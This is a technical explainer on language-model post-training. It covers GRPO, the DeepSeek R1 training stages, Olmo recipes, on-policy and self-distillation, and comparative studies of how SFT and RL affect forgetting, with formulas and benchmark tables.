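$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}=+1.29\qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.375}{0.484}=-0.77$$

Every token in an answer gets the same value, +1.29 if the answer is correct and −0.77 if it is wrong, so false steps that the model later corrected are rewarded and sound steps in a wrong answer are penalized.

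| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly penalizes a rare failure. The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so it learns most from problems it only sometimes solves.

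The full algorithm also allows for slightly old samples. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and trained on them in 16 batches, so the model had already changed 15 times when it reached the last batch. GRPO compares each response's current probability with its probability when sampled, $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

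where clip keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a correct answer gets no further push once it is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. A wrong answer gets none once it is 20% less probable. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10. A correct answer could then become eleven times as probable before the limit applied, and the lower limit never applied at all, since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek found that lower values cut off the signal for many tokens and made the model worse.

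PPO, the older algorithm used to train InstructGPT, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial response. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In a test on mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO at its usual default setting did much worse than GRPO but came close after tuning. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute and tuning.

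### R1-Zero: RL without demonstrations

Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they skipped SFT because human examples of reasoning might have limited what the model would try. They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so the model trained on about 5.3 million of its own responses.

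Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and accuracy and response length both jumped afterwards, so the higher limit probably explains part of the late change.

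Nobody wrote demonstrations for this run, but the base model had already been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's web data included large amounts of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this data gave the model plausible solutions for RL to select from. Researchers still disagree about whether RL creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

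R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. The reward used in training did not discourage any of these problems.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages:

1. **First SFT.** DeepSeek sampled reasoning from R1-Zero and kept responses with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. This gave a few thousand examples.
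2. **First RL.** The reward came from checkers, plus a score for the share of words in the right language. That extra score made the output more readable at a slight cost in performance.
3. **Second SFT.** DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a checkpoint of the first RL stage and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, mostly from DeepSeek-V3's pipeline.
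4. **Final RL.** Checkers scored the reasoning tasks, and reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
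| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* says that both SFT stages started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the columns don't follow one model through continuous training. The second model is the base model fine-tuned on a few thousand edited examples of R1-Zero's output, so its lower AIME score (59.0%, against R1-Zero's 77.9%) is not due to forgetting. Those examples produced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain over the base model's 15.6%, although the base model's score comes from the start of an RL run and the test conditions may have differed.

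The second SFT stage gives similar evidence. A fresh copy of the base model scored 78.1% on AIME after training on filtered responses, slightly more than the 74.0% scored by the model after the first RL stage. RL had produced the successful reasoning, but the fresh copy could then learn it through the ordinary SFT loss. The text was off-policy by the strict definition, since a clearly different version of the model had written it, but both versions shared the same pretraining.

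The RL stages mostly improved the skills they rewarded. The first stage raised AIME by 15 points and IF-Eval by 0.3. The final stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and AIME by 1.7. DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference scores only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to over-optimisation. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

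The choice of judge may also explain some of the gain in preferred answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared 66,000 pairs of answers using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a test in which one model judges another's answers, and the helpfulness model learned from those comparisons. R1's score on Arena-Hard then rose from 75.6% to 92.3% during the final stage. R1 finished below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, so the full pipeline made the assistant more usable but less accurate on those two tests.

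### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' parameters and full training data, whereas DeepSeek released R1's parameters without its full training data. The institute's 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the RL stage could teach mathematics without damaging the model's other behaviour. The institute later released OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and, in March 2026, Olmo Hybrid.

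*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the three stages, but other companies' models wrote much of the text used in them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO then used about 200,000 pairs, and finally a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty used about 105,000 prompts. Before its own RL began, the model had therefore already learned to imitate the outputs of R1, which had been trained with RL.

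A second version of Olmo 3, meant to answer without long reasoning, starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint and trains on another 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed, many from OpenAI's models. In a third version, RL starts directly from the base model, as in R1-Zero. The institute released the intermediate checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues could trace flattery stage by stage.

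*Olmo 3* also reports that RL brought larger improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. How much a stage helps therefore depends on the stages before it, and one developer's gain from RL may be larger or smaller in a recipe with different SFT data or no DPO.

### A teacher that scores every token

A checker needs a known answer, and its single score doesn't show where a response went wrong. On-policy distillation replaces that score with a stronger model's next-token probabilities at every position of the student's response. The usual loss is the reverse KL at each position, averaged over the student's text:

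$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The cheapest version looks only at the token the student chose and treats the difference between the two log-probabilities as an advantage:

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

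If the student sampled a token with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. A response can therefore get a positive advantage for its first step and a strongly negative one for a mistake in the middle, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Teachers can also give probabilities for tokens the student didn't choose. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), the teacher returns the log-probabilities of its 32 most likely tokens at each position. It computes these in a single pass over the finished response, without generating any text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The table shows what each method supplies for a response of 5,000 tokens, close to the average length of R1's SFT examples.

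| Method | Who writes the response | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | An outside source | 5,000 target tokens |
| GRPO | The student | 1 score |
| On-policy distillation, chosen token only | The student | 5,000 numbers |
| On-policy distillation, top 32 tokens | The student | 160,000 numbers |
| On-policy distillation, whole vocabulary | The student | Over 500 million numbers |

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. It carries 0.95 bits on average when the model succeeds three times in eight, but only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. Counting the numbers a teacher supplies exaggerates distillation's advantage, because most of them are close to zero and neighbouring positions carry overlapping information. These numbers also reflect only the teacher's predictions. If the teacher gives a high probability to a wrong step, distillation teaches that step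 in detail, while a checker would still mark the answer wrong.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution they need. DeepSeek reports that using only the teacher's probability for the chosen token gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. *MOPD* (2026) found that updates based on the chosen token performed about as well as updates based on the teacher's top tokens. DeepSeek's models are far larger, which may explain the difference.

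### A teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation needs a stronger model, and a developer who wants to teach something new may have only demonstrations. Shenfeld and others proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. The teacher is a copy of the student with a worked demonstration in its prompt. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compare it with SFT, which uses the next-token loss given earlier with the demonstration as its target. For a prompt $x$ with demonstration $d$, the SDFT loss is

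$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the student's own response. At each position $t$, $p_t=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the student's distribution over the next token, and $q_t=\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,d,y_{<t})$ is the teacher's, which also depends on the demonstration $d$. The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the student's, so they start at the base model's values and change more slowly than the student's.

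Suppose the demonstration looks up the weather by city name, but the student starts its response by entering a postcode. SFT ignores that response and trains the student to reproduce the demonstration word for word. In SDFT, the teacher, which is given the demonstration, scores the student's response and assigns the postcode a low probability. If the student enters the city name but words the rest differently, the teacher may give most of the wording a high probability, and the update will be small.

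At the start of training, teacher and student have identical parameters, so the signal comes entirely from the demonstration in the teacher's prompt. Like other forms of distillation, SDFT gives a whole distribution at every position. But it can teach only what the model can pick up from reading an example, because a teacher that can't follow the demonstration is no better than the student.

This form of the loss puts the teacher's distribution first in the KL divergence, so it uses forward KL at each position of the text the student wrote. This pairing is one of the crossed combinations that Piskorz and colleagues described. Shenfeld and others presented SDFT as a way to learn without forgetting, but Joshi and colleagues dispute that it has this advantage over SFT.

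### Specialists merged into one model

Training one model on many skills in turn can improve one skill but weaken another. In the leading open recipes of 2026, developers address this by training a separate specialist for each kind of task and then combining the specialists through on-policy distillation. They call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Lambert traces it to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

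*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three training stages. Xiaomi first ran SFT on millions of examples whose responses were written by its own specialist checkpoints. It then used RL to train teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In the last stage, the student answered prompts from all these areas, and the teacher for each area scored the student's tokens. By default, Xiaomi added an outcome reward, such as a GRPO advantage, to the teacher's signal, so the student could in principle surpass its teacher.

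| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp, web search | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

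The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of the report's twelve tests, mostly by less than one point. It recovered only about a third of the gap in web search, and it got worse at creative writing.

"Itself" in the table means that no specialist beat the student as it stood before this stage. A frozen copy of the student can also serve as a teacher. Its signal starts at zero and pulls the student back if the student drifts, much like a KL penalty. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the copy in Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 as an anchor for prompts on which the other teachers would push the student into unfamiliar territory.

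DeepSeek adopted the same plan for its V4 models. It trained more than ten specialists with SFT and then GRPO, and replaced its former mixed RL stage entirely with distillation. It also stopped using separate reward models for tasks without a checker. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model being trained judges responses to these tasks against written rubrics, and RL improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs few human labels. However, because the same parameters are used for writing and judging, the model may miss some of its own errors.

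*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model using only distillation, with no added reward. Lambert lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as others trained with this approach. The stages that Xiaomi describes for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek describes for V4 do not include SDFT.

Zhao and colleagues often treat distillation as consolidation, meaning that it preserves and transfers behaviour a model has already acquired. That description fits these recipes, in which RL with checkers and rubrics still finds many of the better responses and distillation combines the results in one model.

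### A sequence that works, and the ingredient responsible

Published recipes show that a particular sequence of training stages produces a strong model at full scale, which experiments on small models can't show. But they rarely identify which part of the sequence mattered. In R1's second SFT stage, for example, DeepSeek restarted from the base model, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and included reasoning prompts that the earlier checkers couldn't score. In the final stage, it changed the prompts, the rewards and the randomness of sampling. Companies also seldom publish the sequences they tried and dropped.

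The merging stage is an exception, because researchers have compared alternatives. *MOPD* compared on-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own text, with RL on all areas at once, RL on one area after another, off-policy fine-tuning, and directly merging the specialists' parameters, all on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On-policy distillation beat the next-best method by 5.5 points on a normalised scale and closed between 91% and 95% of the gap between student and teacher in every area.

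Training was stable only when the teachers had the same origin as the student. This may be because related models rarely assign very different probabilities to the same token, so extreme updates under reverse KL are rare. A student's own text may therefore be much less useful when the teacher is unrelated to the student.

The advantage of on-policy text may disappear when the alternatives are carefully tuned. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD, and merging the parameters recovered most of the gains. If these results hold more widely, much of the benefit comes from having good specialists, and it matters less which model generates the text in the last stage.

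R1's second SFT stage worked very well with text from a close relative of the model, but here too, we don't know how much the relationship mattered. To find out, DeepSeek would have needed a second run with the same prompts and equally accurate answers from an unrelated model.

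## Experiments on forgetting: the model's own text against text from elsewhere

Published recipes rarely include a second training run to show how much the source of the text mattered. Researchers have made such comparisons with smaller models, mostly to study forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns something new. Two studies from 2025 concluded that training on the model's own text largely prevents forgetting, but two from the autumn of 2026 found that the learning rate matters far more than the source of the text.

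All four compare accuracy before and after training. With $A_{\text{new}}$ as accuracy on the new task and $A_1,\dots,A_M$ as accuracy on $M$ tests of older abilities,

$$\text{gain}=A_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}}-A_{\text{new}}^{\text{before}}\qquad\qquad\text{drop}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(A_j^{\text{before}}-A_j^{\text{after}}\big)$$

A small drop means little without the gain beside it, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing.

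### RL and SFT on three tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool call. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts with correct answers from other sources, including DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They then measured what the model had lost on six standard tests, which covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

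They trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. In chemistry and tool use, SFT lowered the old scores less at first, but they fell quickly as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT in chemistry.

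A model's test score can drop because its answer format changed, even if it hasn't lost the ability being tested. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. The RL model scored 0.94 on a similarity measure where 1 means no change, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore altered how the model processed text unrelated to the task.

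### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the drop whatever the training method. The best one they found was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

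A developer can compute this without testing any of the model's earlier abilities, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model can do.

The fit between KL and forgetting was closest in a toy task. A small network learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones by naming a number, with any even number counted as correct for an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In a curve fitted to the results, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). KL in the other direction gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved gave 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL was 0.71.

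Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test directly whether KL determines forgetting. They calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL from the starting network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, whereas SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, caused more. In another toy experiment, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with RL matched the RL network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. Low forgetting in the toy task therefore did not require sampling fresh outputs at every step, provided the labels stayed close to what the network already did.

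Those specially chosen labels follow the starting network's own probabilities, with the wrong digits removed. Using them is equivalent to training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, a method that later did badly in language models.

### Own text or wrong answers?

RL differs from SFT both in using the model's own text and in pushing down wrong answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

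| Source of the text | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Elsewhere, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers. SimPO, a method similar to DPO, widens the gap in probability between a correct and an incorrect answer without using a reference model. In this experiment, an outside model wrote the incorrect answers used for SimPO.

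1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. This is good evidence that RL doesn't need negative examples to avoid forgetting. The evidence that negative examples can't help is weaker, because SimPO also uses a different loss and the test covered only one task.

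The comparison was partly a response to Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which handles images and text, on seven tasks in a row. After SFT on the whole sequence, accuracy on ScienceQA had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%. On MMMU, a general test outside the sequence, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while RL raised it to 54.2%.

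Lai and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about the reason. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) describes two rival explanations. One is that variation in the rewards holds back aggressive updates on uncertain examples, and the other is that the model trains on its own text. In a June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues argue that RL concentrates its updates on examples the model can already partly handle. A prompt the model never answers correctly contributes almost nothing to RL, whereas SFT trains the model to copy an answer it could not have produced. They found that neither the KL penalty nor step-by-step reasoning was the main cause.

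This account overlaps with the one based on the model's own text, because a model can't learn from its own correct answers to a problem it never solves. For the same reason, the 1–0 Reinforce result doesn't separate the two accounts. Lai and colleagues' main comparison also has a confound, because they used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $1\times10^{-6}$ for RL. The studies from 2026 suggest that a tenfold difference could explain much of the gap.

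### Correct answers sampled once

Chen and colleagues covered more models and tested how recently a model must have generated its own training text. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks at a time: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then evaluated each trained model on the other two tasks, plus one test of mathematics and two of safety.

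For ordinary SFT, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. The table gives the larger models' gains and drops in percentage points. A negative drop means the old abilities improved. REINFORCE is a simple form of RL that multiplies each update by the raw reward instead of GRPO's advantage.

| Model and task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
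| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the REINFORCE column that GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't explain its resistance to forgetting. The evidence is uneven, because REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in every row and forgot about twice as much as GRPO on the Llama model's IFEval run. They also found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval.

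The same work includes Self-SFT, which keeps the SFT loss but trains the model on its own text. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and Chen and colleagues trained it for two passes on the correct ones. The next table gives the drop for the smaller models, with the KL from the starting model in brackets.

| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT on the 70B model's text | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
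| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

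In three of the six rows, a model trained on its own correct answers forgot more than one trained on the 70B model's answers. So training a model on its own text isn't enough to prevent forgetting if that text was sampled only once. The results also count against Lai and colleagues' account as a full explanation, since Self-SFT leaves out every prompt the starting model never solved, yet models trained with it still forgot a great deal.

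Self-SFT trains the model towards the same kind of target as the labels that beat RL in the toy task. The difference in results probably comes from the training, because a label in the toy task was a single digit, while a language model's answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Five sampled answers per prompt cover very little of what the model might have written, and repeated training on them pushes it towards those exact wordings. Shenfeld and colleagues also chose the best of many toy runs at 15 learning rates, whereas the Self-SFT results in the table come from one default setting.

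Chen and colleagues then had the Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the IFEval or MMLU data, and trained them until accuracy on the new task matched that of ordinary SFT. The models forgot little or nothing, although the loss was still the SFT loss. SFT on text saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. These results suggest that recent text from the model limits forgetting better than text sampled once before training. They don't fully separate recency from repetition, because a model given new answers at each pass also rarely trains on the same wording twice. Training on new answers from the 70B model at each pass would separate the two.

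The KL figures only partly support Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, but the correlation between KL and the drop across all rows was only 0.52. The Qwen model lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU at a KL of 3.0, while the Llama model lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown at a KL of 70.6. Part of the mismatch may arise because a response's KL is summed over its tokens, which makes tasks with answers of different lengths hard to compare.

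Some of the forgetting looks like a lost habit of writing ordinary replies. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after RL on the same task. Joshi and colleagues note that the Countdown demonstrations in the released data contain no reasoning, so the SFT model may have learned to answer everything with a bare equation.

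### Author, KL direction and learning rate

SFT and RL differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the author. Piskorz and colleagues therefore used distillation, where the targets come from the teacher whoever writes the text. They varied three things independently:

- **Author of the text:** student or teacher.
- **KL direction:** forward or reverse.
- **Learning rate:** $1\times10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$.

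The students were Llama models with 1 billion parameters. The teachers were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, trained separately on each task. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and a version of Countdown with three numbers. Every combination ran three times, and seven tests of other abilities measured forgetting.

The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave between 71% and 73% whichever model wrote the text and whatever the learning rate, while reverse KL gave between 35% and 72%. At the low learning rate, average performance on the seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the high rate, it fell by between 11.2 and 14.0 points. With forward KL, lowering the learning rate therefore avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy.

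The learning rate can have such a large effect because these studies mostly used variants of Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The learning rate then largely determines how far each step moves the parameters, even if one loss or one source of text produces much larger gradients than another.

Piskorz and colleagues also blended the two authors. At each position, they sampled the next token from

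$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the student's text, $\lambda=-1$ gives the teacher's, and values beyond these exaggerate the difference between them. Forgetting changed much less along this range than it did with the learning rate. In a single run with Qwen models at the high learning rate, text that favoured the student even led to more forgetting.

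The null result can't be due to the student and teacher writing nearly identical text. Early in training, the students gave the tokens of their own responses an average probability of about 80%, while the teachers gave those tokens only about 20%. The result also didn't depend on training the student on the teacher's whole distribution. In another version, the student learned from one token sampled from the teacher at each position, which is close to ordinary SFT when the teacher also writes the text, and the learning rate still determined how much the student forgot.

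Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text did affect other outcomes. When students trained on three-number Countdown problems were tested on harder four-number ones, those trained mostly on their own text did 10 to 15% better than those trained on the teacher's. This was true for both directions of KL, but the advantage didn't reliably last through a later stage of RL. With longer mathematics answers, the student's own text combined with reverse KL scored highest, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once and treat this result as suggestive.

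Who wrote the training text also affected which habits a student kept. In one experiment, students almost always picked up the habit of reasoning in Spanish from a teacher instructed to do so, except when they trained on their own text with reverse KL. This is probably because the teacher still gave English continuations a reasonable probability once the student had started in English, and reverse KL puts little pressure on a student to adopt alternatives it rarely uses.

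### The earlier experiments with gentler training

The distillation results don't show whether a lower learning rate would also reduce forgetting in the earlier studies' ordinary SFT. Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen and colleagues' settings, keeping the 70B model's answers and changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size (the number of examples averaged for each update). The table gives averages of three runs, in points.

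| Model and task | SFT, original settings: gain / drop | SFT, gentler settings: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

On MMLU, the gentler settings gave the 8-billion-parameter model a larger gain and removed the forgetting. The model trained on text it hadn't written under both the original and the gentler settings, so that text can't have been the only cause of the original 33-point drop. The 1-billion-parameter model still retained more with GRPO, but the difference was about 3 points instead of more than 20.

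Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT at a tenth of the default learning rate. The model forgot less, but it did not reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten passes. The batch size may explain why Joshi and colleagues succeeded. With 12,000 examples, a batch of 128 gives 94 updates per pass, while a batch of 16 gives 750, and enough small updates can add up to a large gain. This explanation is uncertain because the two groups' tests also used text by different authors.

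Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in the tool-use task from the paper that introduced SDFT. In SDFT, the teacher is a copy of the student with a demonstration in its prompt. The table compares two ordinary SFT runs with SDFT, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Following instructions | General knowledge | Average of six old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
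| Before training | 41.2 | 64.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| SFT, rate $5\times10^{-5}$, batch 64 | 67.4 | 47.4 | 40.1 | 70.5 | 54.3 |
| SFT, rate $1\times10^{-5}$, batch 16 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 63.5 |
| SDFT, rate $1\times10^{-5}$, batch 64 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 64.4 |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the harsher run, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but retained 9.27 more points of old ability. A developer who chose settings by tool-use accuracy alone would have picked the harsher run without noticing the greater forgetting.

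Most of that damage was in coding and following instructions, the two tests with written answers. The score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge barely changed, although the score on one of truthfulness fell by about 12 points. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers and by 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests, across tasks and methods. This suggests that harsh fine-tuning damages a model's ability to produce a usable answer more than its knowledge, although the two kinds of test also cover different subjects.

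### SDFT and well-tuned SFT

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained one model on three tasks in sequence in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. With SDFT, the model learned each task and retained the others. With SFT, its accuracy on each task dropped once training on the next began.

Their explanation is again based on KL divergence. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model, which acts as the teacher, was 0.68 nats from the unprompted one, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations. The teacher's answers are therefore correct and close to the student's own. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) supports SDFT with a theoretical model in which SFT erases old lines of reasoning that conflict with the new task.

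Joshi and colleagues reproduced the contrast for two tasks in sequence, science and then tool use. When they lowered the SFT learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage, the model trained with ordinary SFT learned both tasks and kept its science and general abilities about as well as the one trained with SDFT.

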